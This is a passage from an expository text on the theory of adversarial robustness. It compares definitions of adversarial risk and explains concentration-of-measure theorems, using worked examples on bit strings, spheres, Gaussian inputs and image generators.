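Zero ordinary error does not guarantee safety either, if some inputs never occur. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with bit strings. Suppose the first two bits are equal in every string that the distribution produces, the true label is the first bit, and the classifier returns the second. The classifier never errs on the data, but flipping either of these bits makes it wrong, so its error-region risk at a budget of one bit is 1. For zero error-region risk, a classifier must give the true label on every string the attacker can reach, including strings that the distribution never produces.

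Diochnos and colleagues worked out a richer example in which all strings of n bits are equally likely. The true function c, which they call the target, and the learned classifier h are both monotone conjunctions, rules that select some of the bits and output 1 if all the selected bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. One such rule is "bits 1, 5 and 8 are all 1". The functions c and h select |c| and |h| bits respectively, and the budget is the number of bits the adversary may flip.

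Under the prediction-change definition the robustness has an exact formula:

Rob_PC = |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|).

To turn the output from 0 to 1, the attacker must switch on every selected bit that is off, and on average half of the selected bits are off. If all of them are already on, which happens with probability 2^(−|h|), switching one off changes the output, which gives the second term. The corrupted-instance robustness also grows with the length of the learned rule and lies between |h|/4 and |h| + 1/2.

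For the error region, Diochnos and colleagues prove that the robustness is infinite if h = c, and that otherwise

min(|h|, |c|)/16 ≤ Rob_ER ≤ 1 + min(|h|, |c|).

For the upper bound, the attacker switches on all the bits of the shorter rule, so that it outputs 1. If the longer rule also outputs 1, the attacker switches off a bit that only the longer rule selects. The two rules then disagree after at most 1 + min(|h|, |c|) flips. For the lower bound, two rules can disagree only where one of them outputs 1, so the attacker has to switch on the missing bits of at least one rule. The factor 1/16 is loose, and in the experiments the robustness was about half the length of the shorter rule.

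Suppose the target selects 5 bits and the learned rule selects 50, including those 5. The prediction-change robustness is 25 bits. The error-region robustness is at most 6 bits, and a direct calculation gives 2.5, because the attacker only has to switch on whichever of the 5 target bits are off. The true label is then 1, but the learned rule still outputs 0 because at least one of its other 45 bits is almost certainly off.

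| Learned rule | Ordinary error | Prediction-change robustness | Corrupted-instance robustness | Error-region robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bits, including the target's 5 | 3.1% | 25 | 24.3 | 2.5 |
| exactly the target's 5 bits | 0 | 2.53 | 2.53 | infinite |

The faulty rule is about ten times as robust as the perfect one under the first two definitions, but less robust under the error-region definition. The risks differ even more. With a budget of 6 bits, an attacker can move every string into the error region of the 50-bit rule, so the error-region risk is 1. At the same budget, the corrupted-instance risk is 3.1%, no more than the ordinary error, and the prediction-change risk is about one in 60 million.

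The prediction-change figure is large because a rule that needs 50 particular bits to be on outputs 1 for only one string in 2^50, which makes it practically the constant classifier of the previous section. The rule errs only by outputting 0 when the true label is 1, so an attacker who starts from a correctly classified string with true label 0 has to change the true label to cause an error. The strict definition of Suggala and colleagues leaves out such cases, so under it the rule's risk would be practically zero. Whether the risk should be 1 or 0 depends on whether keeping the same output when the true label changes counts as a lack of robustness, and no measurement will decide that.

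### What two learning algorithms produced

Diochnos and colleagues trained two known algorithms on 100-bit strings to test whether a sensible learning procedure would return something like a 50-bit rule for a 5-bit target. They used 30 target sizes (every size from 1 to 25, then 30, 50, 75, 99 and 100). For each size they did 500 runs, each with a random target and fresh training data, and estimated the learned rule's robustness by attacking another 10,000 random strings.

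The first algorithm, FIND-S, begins with the rule that selects all 100 bits. For each training string with label 1, it drops every bit that is off in that string, since the target cannot include that bit. The learned rule therefore always includes every bit of the target. Each run used 7,232 training strings, the number that a standard bound requires for an error of at most 1% with 95% probability.

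How well this works depends on the probability that a string has label 1, which is 2^(−|c|). With a 5-bit target, the training set contains about 226 such strings, which soon eliminate every irrelevant bit. With a 20-bit target, fewer than 1% of training sets contain even one, so the algorithm almost always returns the 100-bit rule it started with. That rule's ordinary error is about one in a million, so it would pass any test of ordinary error.

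For targets of 1 to 8 bits, FIND-S always found the exact target, so the measured error-region robustness was infinite. From 20 bits up, prediction-change and corrupted-instance robustness were almost identical, at about 50 bits, half the length of the learned rule. Error-region robustness was about half the length of the target, or 10 bits for a 20-bit target and 25 for a 50-bit one. For the 20-bit target, the definitions give values that differ by a factor of five, on a classifier trained by a textbook method and with hardly any ordinary error.

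The two largest targets show the same discontinuity as the tilted hyperplane. With a target of 99 bits, the 100-bit rule is wrong about exactly one string out of 2^100, and the error-region robustness is about 50. With a target of 100 bits, the initial rule is already the target, so the robustness is infinite. The difference is less alarming than it sounds because flipping 50 of 100 bits replaces a string with an unrelated one, but it shows that a finite average distance has little to do with the number of mistakes.

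The second algorithm, the Swapping Algorithm, comes from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's mathematical model of evolution. It keeps one rule at a time, compares it on sample data with rules that add a bit, drop a bit or swap one bit for another, and moves to a better rule if it finds one. At the accuracy Diochnos and colleagues set, it never selects more than 8 bits. It finds targets of up to 8 bits exactly, and for longer targets it ends with an 8-bit rule whose error is at most 1%.

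Here the learned rule is never longer than the target, so |h| and min(|h|, |c|) are equal and the theorems predict similar values under all three definitions. The measured values were also similar. The error-region values differed slightly from the others for targets of 9 to 19 bits. From 20 bits up, all three were almost the same, close to the 4 bits that the prediction-change formula gives for an 8-bit rule. Prediction change stayed slightly above the other two, which count misclassified strings as distance zero. On the same targets and distribution, the choice of definition therefore hardly matters for this algorithm, though it matters a great deal for the other.

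FIND-S failed on long targets because random strings almost never have label 1, and a better algorithm would have the same problem. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that, with a number of random examples polynomial in n, a learner can achieve low error-region risk on monotone conjunctions when the attacker's budget, the number of bits it may flip, is on the order of log n, but not when the budget grows faster than that. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) strengthens this result by showing that the learner needs a number of examples exponential in the budget. The proof takes two conjunctions that share no bits, each twice as long as the budget. With probability one half, both conjunctions give the same label to every example, even in an exponentially large sample, so the learner cannot tell which is the target. Their error-region risk relative to each other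 stays above a fixed constant, so whatever the learner outputs must have high risk against at least one of them.

The obstacle disappears if the learner can ask for the true label of strings it chooses. Every monotone conjunction labels the string with all bits on as 1. The learner switches off one bit of that string at a time, leaving the others on, and the label drops to 0 exactly when the target selects that bit. For strings of 100 bits, 100 queries identify the target and make the error-region robustness infinite. By contrast, when the target had 20 bits, 7,232 random examples almost always left FIND-S with its initial rule.

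## Why any imperfect classifier is vulnerable in a concentrated space

In the previous section, the classifier that erred only where x₁ > 4, far from ordinary inputs, had a much lower risk than the tilted one. In many high-dimensional distributions, an imperfect classifier's errors cannot be confined to such a distant region. Any set of inputs whose probability is not extremely small lies close to nearly every input, whatever the set's shape, and this includes the region where a classifier errs. Mathematicians call this property concentration of measure. Vitali Milman developed the idea in the early 1970s from earlier work by Paul Lévy.

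### Half of a sphere, slightly enlarged

The unit sphere in n dimensions is the set of all points at distance 1 from the origin. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so if we pick a point on the sphere uniformly at random, each square averages 1/n by symmetry. The first coordinate, x₁, therefore has a typical size of 1/√n, which is 0.58 in three dimensions but only 0.036 in 784. In high dimensions, nearly the whole sphere lies in a thin band around the equator, x₁ = 0.

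If we take the lower half of the sphere, where x₁ ≤ 0, and add every point within distance 0.1 of it, the enlarged set reaches a height of about 0.1. In three dimensions it covers 55% of the sphere. In 784 dimensions, a height of 0.1 is 2.8 standard deviations above the equator, so the enlarged set covers 99.7%. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, it covers all but about 0.000002%.

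The b-expansion of a set A, written A_b, contains all points within distance b of A. Lévy showed that, among all subsets of the sphere with a given probability, a cap (everything above or below a certain height) has the smallest expansion. The lower half is a cap, so any other set that covers half the sphere, such as stripes or scattered specks, has an expansion at least as large as the lower half's.

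The concentration function α(b) describes this for any distribution and metric. It is the largest probability that can remain outside the b-expansion of a set with probability at least one half:

α(b) = 1 − inf { Pr[A_b] : Pr[A] ≥ 1/2 }.

On the sphere in 784 dimensions, α(0.1) is about 0.3%. For inputs whose coordinates are independent standard normals, as in the previous section, half-spaces replace caps and α(b) = 1 − Φ(b). This is 16% at b = 1, 2.3% at b = 2 and 0.1% at b = 3.

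Some distributions are not concentrated. Suppose half of the inputs lie in one tight cluster and half in another, ten units away. Expanding one cluster by 5 units includes no points from the other, so α(5) is still one half. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether real images are more like this example or a concentrated distribution.

### The theorem and its proof

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that concentration turns a small ordinary error into a large error-region risk.

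**Theorem.** Let e be the ordinary error of h. If e > α(b₁), then R_ER(b₁) > 1/2. If also α(b₂) ≤ γ, then R_ER(b₁ + b₂) ≥ 1 − γ.

The theorem holds however h works, however it was trained and whatever the true labelling function c is. If E is the error region, an input x has an error-region adversarial example within distance b when x lies in E_b. So R_ER(b) = Pr[E_b], and the theorem is about how fast E expands as b grows. Because α only covers sets with probability at least one half, and E is much smaller, the proof first applies α to the set of safe inputs.

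1. Suppose that R_ER(b₁) were at most 1/2. Let S be the set of inputs that are farther than b₁ from every error. Then Pr[S] ≥ 1/2.
2. By the definition of α, the b₁-expansion of S has probability at least 1 − α(b₁), which is more than 1 − e.
3. The error region E has probability e. Two sets whose probabilities add up to more than 1 must overlap, so some error x lies within b₁ of a point y in S.
4. This is impossible, because every point of S is farther than b₁ from every error. So R_ER(b₁) > 1/2.
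5. The set E_b₁ now has probability above one half, so α covers it directly. Expanding it by a further b₂ leaves out at most α(b₂) ≤ γ. By the triangle inequality, every point in the result is within b₁ + b₂ of an error. So R_ER(b₁ + b₂) ≥ 1 − γ.

The proof uses the true labels only to decide which inputs belong to E. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that it works for any set of undesired inputs, and they use this to derive a version for the prediction-change definition, which the next section covers.

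The theorem also limits robustness, the integral of 1 − R_ER(b) over all budgets. Up to b₁ the integrand is at most 1 − e, because the risk never falls below the ordinary error. At a budget of b₁ + z it is at most α(z). Hence

Rob_ER ≤ (1 − e)·b₁ + ∫₀^∞ α(z) dz.

For standard normal inputs and an error of 1%, b₁ is 2.33 and the bound is 2.70. The largest value that any error region of that size can reach is 2.33, so the bound from the general argument is nearly tight here.

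### The exact bound for Gaussian inputs

When e is 1%, the theorem says nothing about budgets below 2.33 for normally distributed inputs. A sharper result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, covers every budget. Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson proved it in 1974, and Christer Borell proved it independently a year later. In the form that *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) uses, a set with probability Φ(a) has a b-expansion with probability at least Φ(a + b). Taking the error region as the set gives

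R_ER(b) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) + b),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. To see where the formula comes from, let the error region be the half-space x₁ ≤ −2.33, which has probability 1%. Its b-expansion is x₁ ≤ −2.33 + b, which has probability Φ(−2.33 + b). Half-spaces expand least, as the previous section mentioned, and only they attain equality, a fact on which a proof in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) relies.

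| Budget b | Lowest possible risk when e = 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 2.33 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4.65 | 99% |

These figures do not depend on the dimension, but the length of a typical input does. In 3,072 dimensions that length is about 55, so a change of 4% of the input's length is enough to bring the risk to one half, and a change of 8% is enough to bring it to 99%.

The bound gives the lowest risk possible for an ordinary error of e, and a given classifier's risk can be much higher. For the classifier tilted by one degree, which has an error of 0.56%, the bound at budget 1 is only 6%, but the actual risk is 68%.

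Improving the classifier's accuracy raises the limit very slowly. The budget at which the risk must reach one half is −Φ⁻¹(e).

| Ordinary error | Budget for a risk of one half |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 |

Reducing the error rate by a factor of ten million therefore increases the distance by less than a factor of three. For the distance to reach half the length of a typical input in 3,072 dimensions, the ordinary error would have to fall below 10^−168.

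If normally distributed noise is added to one photograph, the noisy copies follow a normal distribution exactly, even though photographs in general do not. Ford and colleagues applied the inequality to such copies. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a classifier errs on a share μ of the noisy copies, then half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With σ = 0.1, μ = 1% and 3,072 dimensions, this distance is 0.23, while a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away from the original photograph. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Ford and colleagues estimated the median distance to an error for five trained models by running an attack from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. The estimates for all five were close to the limit. These results depend on giving every noisy copy the label of its original, so the "errors" are errors under the corrupted-instance definition.

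### Lévy families and the question of scale

In a concentrated family of spaces, α falls quickly as the dimension grows. A sequence of spaces, one for each dimension n, is a normal Lévy family if there are constants k₁ and k₂ such that

α_n(b) ≤ k₁ · exp(−k₂ · b² · n).

To apply the theorem, find the budgets at which the right-hand side equals e and γ:

b₁ = √(ln(k₁/e) / (k₂n)) and b₂ = √(ln(k₁/γ) / (k₂n)).

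Any budget larger than b₁ + b₂ brings the risk to at least 1 − γ. For fixed e and γ, this budget shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. (In their statement of the result, Mahloujifar and colleagues put both logarithms under one root, which makes the budget too small. For a Gaussian half-space with an error of 1%, it would give a risk of 99% at a budget where the true risk is 95%. Their proof needs the sum of the two roots.)

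The necessary budget still shrinks to zero when the error e falls with the dimension n more slowly than exponentially. An error of exp(−√n) falls slowly enough, and in 3,072 dimensions it is about one in 10^24.

Many familiar spaces are normal Lévy families. Mahloujifar and colleagues list the sphere, the normal distribution, the solid ball and the cube with uniform distributions, the rotations of n-dimensional space, and the orderings of n objects. They also list every product distribution, where an input has n independent parts, under Hamming distance, which is the number of parts that differ. They remark that natural spaces seem more likely to be Lévy families than not.

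Papers on this subject give the size of the necessary change as order 1/√n or order √n, depending on the units. Diochnos and colleagues, for instance, cite a result about spheres as a bound of order √n, although the original has 1/√n. The definition of a Lévy family normalises the metric so that two random inputs are typically about 1 apart. Hamming distance between random bit strings is typically n/2, and multiplying all distances by n turns 1/√n into √n. The table gives the change that raises the risk from 1% to 50% for the least vulnerable error region in 3,072 dimensions.

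| Space | Order of the change | Change at n = 3,072 | Typical distance between inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit sphere, ℓ2 | 1/√n | 0.042 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Standard normal, ℓ2 | constant | 2.33 | 78 | 3% |
| Random bit strings, Hamming | √n | 65 | 1,536 | 4% |

In all three spaces, the change as a share of the typical distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

### Bit strings and other product distributions

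For uniformly random strings of n bits, the sets that expand least are Hamming balls, such as all the strings with at most k ones. Diochnos and colleagues used this to bound the error-region risk of any classifier on such strings. The number of ones in a random string averages n/2, with a standard deviation of √n/2. If the error region consists of the 1% of strings with the fewest ones, its edge lies 2.33 standard deviations, or about 1.17√n ones, below the average. Each flip changes the count by one, so the attacker needs about 1.17√n flips to bring the risk to one half and about 2.34√n to bring it to 99%. For strings of 10,000 bits, these are 117 and 234 flips.

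In general, going from an error of e to a risk of r takes about

√n · (Φ⁻¹(r) − Φ⁻¹(e)) / 2

flips when n is large. Direct calculation for strings of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 bits agrees with the formula. For strings of every length, Diochnos and colleagues proved somewhat larger bounds of 1.52√n and 3.04√n.

The rules that FIND-S learned in the previous section are well within this limit. For the 20-bit target, where the error was about one in a million, the limit on the average distance to the nearest error is about 24 flips, and the measured distance was 10.

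If the parts of an input are independent but not uniform, the exact shape of the least expanding set may be unknown, but the theorem doesn't require it. Mahloujifar and colleagues use an inequality by Michel Talagrand that holds for every product distribution: the b-expansion of a set S has probability at least 1 − exp(−b²/n)/Pr[S]. For an error of 1%, changing up to 2.30√n parts is enough for a risk of one half, roughly twice as many as the exact calculation gives for random bits.

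The same inequality applies to training sets, because a set of m independently drawn examples is an input with m independent parts. Suppose a deterministic learning algorithm produces an unacceptable classifier from 1% of possible training sets of 10,000 examples. An attacker who sees the whole set can then make the algorithm fail 99% of the time by replacing at most about 303 examples. The replacements all carry their correct labels, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack.

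### Two spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (often cited by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the geometric explanation on data whose true labels are known exactly. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point lies on.

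Their attack follows the gradient of the network's loss, as other attacks do, but after each step it moves the point back onto the sphere where it started. The point therefore keeps its true label, however far it moves. Truth proximity, which is an assumption for images, holds here by construction, so any misclassification the attack finds is a real error.

A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new points, half from each sphere. The attack still found errors near ordinary points. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error it found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The attack found no errors on fully trained networks in fewer than 100 dimensions, though some may have existed.

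Their theorem links the two quantities. Let p be a classifier's accuracy on the inner sphere, with 0.5 ≤ p < 1. Then the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n.

The proof again uses the fact that, among sets of equal size, a cap expands least. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere in 500 dimensions begins at a height of about 2.33/√500 = 0.10, close to the equator, so most points are close to the cap. The limit on the average distance to the nearest error rises slowly as accuracy improves. Doubling it from 0.10 to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000. An error rate of one in ten million would allow a distance of 0.23, so the measured 0.18 fits the theorem.

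To test whether trained networks come near this upper limit, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, with four runs for each combination of three architectures and five training set sizes. The largest had eight layers and 29 million parameters. They repeatedly measured the error rate and the distance to the nearest error during training, as long as a sample of a million random points still contained errors. All the networks stayed close to the limit. A few seemed slightly better than the theorem permits, which is possible because the attack sometimes misses the nearest error and so overstates the distance.

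A "quadratic network" can misclassify very few points and still have errors near typical points. It computes a weighted sum of the squares of 500 rotated coordinates and classifies the point as "inner" if the sum is below 1. It makes no errors exactly when all 500 weights lie between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. On a random point the squares are all small, so the sum is close to the average weight (times 1.69 on the outer sphere), and weights that are too high cancel out weights that are too low. An attacker can undo the cancellation by shifting the point towards the axes whose weights are wrong.

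After training on a million points, the quadratic network made no errors on 20 million fresh ones, although most of its weights were outside the permitted range. (The paper's text gives 325 faulty weights and an estimated error rate of 10^−20, but a caption gives 394 and 10^−11.) With an unlimited supply of training points, all 500 weights fell within the range, and the network had no adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues also started a run from a perfect network. The average loss kept falling, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors, because training minimizes the average loss and doesn't require the complete absence of errors.

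In their review of earlier work, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues wrongly say that the paper on spheres shows that adversarial examples exist "even for an optimal classifier". The theorem requires p to be less than 1. At p = 1, Φ⁻¹(p) is infinite and the bound is vacuous, and in the experiment the perfect quadratic network had no errors and no adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues use the word "optimal" for networks that are as robust as their error rate allows. A perfect classifier must change its answer somewhere between radius 1 and radius 1.3, but that is because the point moves from one class to the other, and the theorem isn't about such moves. The same review correctly limits the theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues to classifiers that make some errors.

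### What the theorem requires and what it leaves open

The theorem requires e > α(b₁). Since α is never negative, no budget meets this condition when e = 0, so the theorem implies nothing about a classifier that never errs on the data. Such a classifier may be perfectly robust or completely vulnerable, and the bit-string rules of the previous section included both cases. No attack could make the exact conjunction wrong, but a single flip was always enough to cause an error in the classifier that read the second bit instead of the first.

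A large error-region risk also doesn't mean that an attacker can keep the true label unchanged. Suppose inputs are standard normal, the true label is c(x) = sign(x₁), and a classifier is correct except where x₁ > 2.33, where it outputs −1. Its ordinary error is 1%, and its error-region risk at budget 4.65 is 99%. But every misclassified point has true label +1, so an input with true label −1 can reach one only by changing its true label. Only half of all inputs therefore have an adversarial example that keeps the original label, and a larger budget doesn't increase that share.

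The bound is also a limited explanation of adversarial examples in real networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, considers whether the bound accounts for them and answers "likely not by itself". The bound describes how sets expand, regardless of the network's architecture, and a robust classifier may exist even if current training methods cannot find it.

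The theorem, like the definition of risk, concerns whether an adversarial example exists, not whether anyone can find it. The third step of the proof adds two probabilities to show that two sets overlap, but it doesn't show where. Suppose an input is 2.33 away from a half-space error region in 3,072 dimensions. A step of that length in exactly the right direction produces an error, but an equally long step in a random direction typically changes the distance to the region by only about 0.04. Attackers do better by following the network's gradient, which the theorem doesn't use.

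## Why the other definitions condemn even a perfect classifier

The error-region theorem applies only to classifiers that sometimes err. The theorems for the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions also apply to a perfect classifier. On the data these theorems assume, a perfect classifier counts as vulnerable on almost every input, because changes of the size they allow alter the true label along with the prediction.

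### The prediction-change theorem

Mahloujifar and colleagues proved the prediction-change version in an appendix to their paper on concentration. It uses the same concentration function α.

**Theorem.** Suppose that h gives no label with probability greater than 1 − s, where 0 < s ≤ 1/2. If α(b₁) < s/2 and α(b₂) ≤ γ/2, then R_PC(b₁ + b₂) ≥ 1 − γ.

With s = 0.01, the condition excludes only classifiers that give one label to more than 99% of inputs. The proof divides the labels into two groups and shows that most inputs lie close to inputs from both groups.

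1. Choose the groups so that the smaller one has a probability above s/2. If one label has a probability above 1/2, the other labels form the smaller group, with a probability of at least s. If no label is that common but some label has a probability above s/2, that label forms the smaller group by itself. If every label has a probability of s/2 or less, add labels together until the total first exceeds s/2. The total is then at most s, and so at most 1/2.
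2. Let A be the set of inputs whose prediction belongs to the smaller group. The proof in the previous section works for any set in place of the error region. Since Pr[A] > s/2 > α(b₁), the expansion of A by b₁ + b₂ has probability at least 1 − γ/2.
3. The other inputs form a set B with probability at least 1/2. By the definition of α, the expansion of B by b₂ already has probability at least 1 − γ/2.
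4. All but a share γ of the inputs therefore lie within b₁ + b₂ of both A and B. Wherever such an input starts, the attacker can move it into the other set, and its prediction changes.

Neither the statement nor the proof uses the true labelling function c or the ordinary error e, so the same bound applies to a perfect classifier, a mediocre one and one that labels each input by a coin toss fixed in advance. The bound also holds for the corrupted-instance risk, which is never smaller than the prediction-change risk.

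With two equally likely labels, the argument requires only one budget and gives R_PC(b) ≥ 1 − 2α(b). For standard normal inputs, this bound is 2Φ(b) − 1. The perfect linear classifier computed earlier has exactly this risk, so the bound cannot be improved. A budget of 2.58 brings the risk to 99%. For a classifier that gives one label to 99% of inputs, the theorem requires a budget of 5.15, which is still under 7% of the typical distance between two inputs in 3,072 dimensions.

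The attacker can even choose the new label. If h assigns that label with probability greater than α(b₁), and α(b₂) ≤ γ, then at least a fraction 1 − γ of inputs lie within b₁ + b₂ of an input with that label. For example, if inputs are standard normal and h assigns the label to a tenth of them, a budget of 3.61 lets the attacker reach that label from 99% of inputs.

### Images from a smooth generator

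The pixels of a photograph do not follow a normal distribution. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, by Alhussein Fawzi, Hamza Fawzi and Omar Fawzi, needs only the weaker assumption that a smooth function turns normally distributed noise into images. Many image generators work this way. The generator g takes a latent vector z, a list of d independent standard normal numbers, and returns the image g(z). In the simplest case, smoothness means that

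‖g(z) − g(z')‖ ≤ L · ‖z − z'‖

for some constant L, so that a small step in the latent space produces a small change in the image.

A classifier of images also divides the latent space, since every z gets the label h(g(z)). The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies there, however complicated the images are. Suppose K labels are equally likely. The latent vectors that don't have a given label have probability 1 − 1/K, which we can write as Φ(a), and expanding that set by t gives it a probability of at least Φ(a + t). The increase consists of vectors that have the label but lie within t of one that doesn't. Adding up the increases over all K labels shows that a share of at least

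K · [Φ(a + t) − Φ(a)]

of the images can change their label when the latent vector moves by t. By smoothness, the image itself moves by at most L·t.

| Number of equally likely labels | Latent distance that changes the label of half the images |
|---|---|
| 2 | at most 0.67 |
| 10 | at most 0.36 |
| 1,000 | at most 0.20 |

A latent vector with 100 entries has a typical length of 10, so these steps are small. More labels make the classifier easier to fool because there are more boundaries. The bound is exact when the smoothness inequality is an equality and the classifier's boundary is a hyperplane in the latent space. Other boundaries can make the classifier much easier to fool. For example, if two labels alternate in a checkerboard of unit cells across a 100-dimensional latent space, a step of 0.05 can change the label of more than 99% of the images.

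The Fawzis distinguish in-distribution attacks, which may use only images that the generator can produce, from unconstrained attacks, which may use any image. For each kind, the distance is the size of the smallest change that alters the classifier's label. The unconstrained distance is never larger than the in-distribution distance, and any classifier can be modified so that the unconstrained distance is at least half the in-distribution one. The modified classifier finds the generated image nearest to its input and labels that image instead. Suppose it gives different labels to a generated image x and an altered image x'. The generated image nearest to x' then has a different label from x. It is no farther from x' than x is, so its distance from x is at most twice the distance from x to x'.

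The in-distribution version matters most here because the generator can produce the altered image, so the image cannot be dismissed as an input that never occurs naturally. If the classifier is perfect, the altered image truly belongs to another class.

To get numerical baselines, the Fawzis trained a DCGAN generator with 100 latent dimensions on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The table gives the size of the change that is enough to change the classifier's label for a quarter of the images, as a fraction of the typical length of the image (or of the latent vector).

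| Data and kind of change | Theoretical bound | Tested networks |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, latent | 1.6% | 0.61% to 0.66% |
| SVHN, in-distribution | 36% | 3.1% to 3.3% |
| SVHN, unconstrained | 36% | 0.39% to 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, latent | 1.6% | 0.25% to 0.36% |
| CIFAR-10, in-distribution | 10% | 0.48% to 0.83% |
| CIFAR-10, unconstrained | 10% | 0.02% to 0.2% |

In the latent space, the tested networks come within a factor of about 2.5 of the bound on SVHN, but in the image space the gap is far larger. Changes fifty times smaller than the bound fooled even the most robust CIFAR-10 network, which was trained on altered images. Part of the gap comes from the estimate of smoothness, which the Fawzis consider conservative, and the rest is vulnerability that the theorem does not explain.

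None of these measurements used a true label, since the generator supplies images without any.

### The sphere and the cube

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes each class by a probability density on the sphere or on the cube of images with pixels between 0 and 1. It says that an input from a given class has an adversarial example within b if the classifier assigns any other class to some point within distance b of the input. This is a corrupted-instance definition, because it compares the classifier's label with the class that produced the input. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it a prediction-change definition. The two kinds of definition coincide for a perfect classifier, and otherwise their risks differ by at most e.

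On the sphere, let V be the peak density of a class relative to the uniform density. If h gives the class's label to at most half of the sphere, then h misclassifies, or an attacker can make it misclassify, at least

1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)b²/2)

of the class's inputs. The proof considers the points that h labels correctly and that are farther than b from any other label. The other labels cover at least half the sphere, so their expansion by b leaves out very little of it. The class can put at most V times that much probability on what remains. For a class spread evenly over half the sphere in 784 dimensions (V = 2), a budget of 0.1 is enough for 97.5% of its inputs.

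The cube has no simple shape that expands least, so Shafahi and colleagues map normally distributed vectors onto it and use the Gaussian inequality. With U as the peak density of the class, they print the ℓ2 bound as

1 − U · exp(−2πb²)/(2πb).

Their proof, however, yields exp(−πb²), and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct the printed exponent as a typo. The printed version is false. If the cube is cut in half at right angles to its long diagonal, in 3,072 dimensions, the share of the cube farther than 2 from one of the halves is about 2 in 10¹², twice the printed upper bound. With the corrected exponent and a class that fills half the cube (U = 2), at least 98.6% of the class's inputs are within a budget of 1. For comparison, two random points in this cube are typically about 23 apart.

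For changes to a limited number of pixels, the corresponding bound is 1 − 2U · exp(−b²/n). The ℓ2 formula still holds in the ℓ∞ norm, but at budgets below 1 it often guarantees nothing. A sharper form also uses the share of the cube that has the class's label. If a class is spread evenly over a thousandth of the cube, at least about 23% of its inputs must have an adversarial example within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

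The bound gives no information when the peak density U is too large. At b = 1 this happens once U reaches 145, and U can be enormous in high dimensions. If a class is spread evenly over a box with sides of 0.9 instead of 1 in 3,072 dimensions, U is about 10¹⁴⁰, and the bound gives no information at any budget up to 10. This does not mean the data are safe, because two classes that each fill half of that smaller box are nearly as vulnerable as they would be on the full cube.

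Shafahi and colleagues also show that higher dimension alone does not make adversarial examples harder to avoid. They enlarge each MNIST image by replacing every pixel with a k × k block of identical pixels. If a perturbation budget of b fools every possible classifier of the original images with a given probability, a budget of k·b does the same for the enlarged ones, and the converse holds too. As vectors, the enlarged images are also k times as long, so the relative change is the same. Shafahi and colleagues consider it ill-posed to ask whether adversarial examples are inevitable, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the metric.

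### A perfect classifier on a divided cube

Suppose the inputs fill the cube evenly and the true class depends on the first pixel alone. It is "dark" if x₁ < 1/2 and "light" otherwise. Let h = c. The nearest input with a different prediction is |x₁ − 1/2| away, so for budgets up to 1/2,

R_PC(b) = R_CI(b) = 2b.

At b = 1/2 the risk is 1 under both definitions, so every input outside a set of probability zero has an adversarial example. The figures are the same in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and changing a single pixel is always enough. The error-region risk is zero, as it is for any perfect classifier.

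Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues write that Shafahi and colleagues' result covers even "perfect" classifiers. That is correct under the definition in use, but the perfect classifier is penalised here only because its output changes when the true label changes. A classifier that always outputs "dark" has a corrupted-instance risk of one half at every budget, so its risk is lower than the perfect classifier's once b exceeds 1/4.

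### Applying the theorem to the true labels

The prediction-change theorem holds for any function that assigns labels to inputs, and the true labelling function c is one. With c in place of h, the prediction-change risk becomes t(b), the probability that the attacker can change the true label within the budget. If no true label has a probability above 1 − s, the theorem gives

t(b₁ + b₂) ≥ 1 − γ.

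Truth proximity means that t is zero at that budget. So strong concentration, a true labelling that is not almost constant, and truth proximity cannot all hold at the same budget b.

Any two of the three conditions can hold together. If a hyperplane divides normally distributed inputs into two classes, the inputs are concentrated and their labels vary, but small perturbations often change the true label. If the second class is very rare, say the half-space x₁ < −6 with a probability of one in a billion, the inputs are still concentrated and a perturbation budget of 1 leaves nearly every true label unchanged, but the labels barely vary. The two distant clusters from the previous section, with one class in each, have varied and stable labels but no concentration.

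This is a derivation, and Mahloujifar and colleagues do not apply their theorem to c. They do write that the definitions coincide in natural settings such as image classification, which is true only if truth proximity holds at the budget in question. If they are right, images are not concentrated at that budget.

A direct argument shows how much concentration has to give way. Divide the true labels into two groups that each have probability one half, for example five of ten equally common digits and the other five. Consider the inputs whose true label cannot change within b, a share of 1 − t(b). Those in one group lie outside the b-expansion of the other, so each group contains at most α(b) of them. Hence

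α(b) ≥ (1 − t(b))/2.

If truth proximity holds everywhere, α(b) is 50%, the largest value it can take. If 1% of inputs violate it, α(b) is at least 49.5%.

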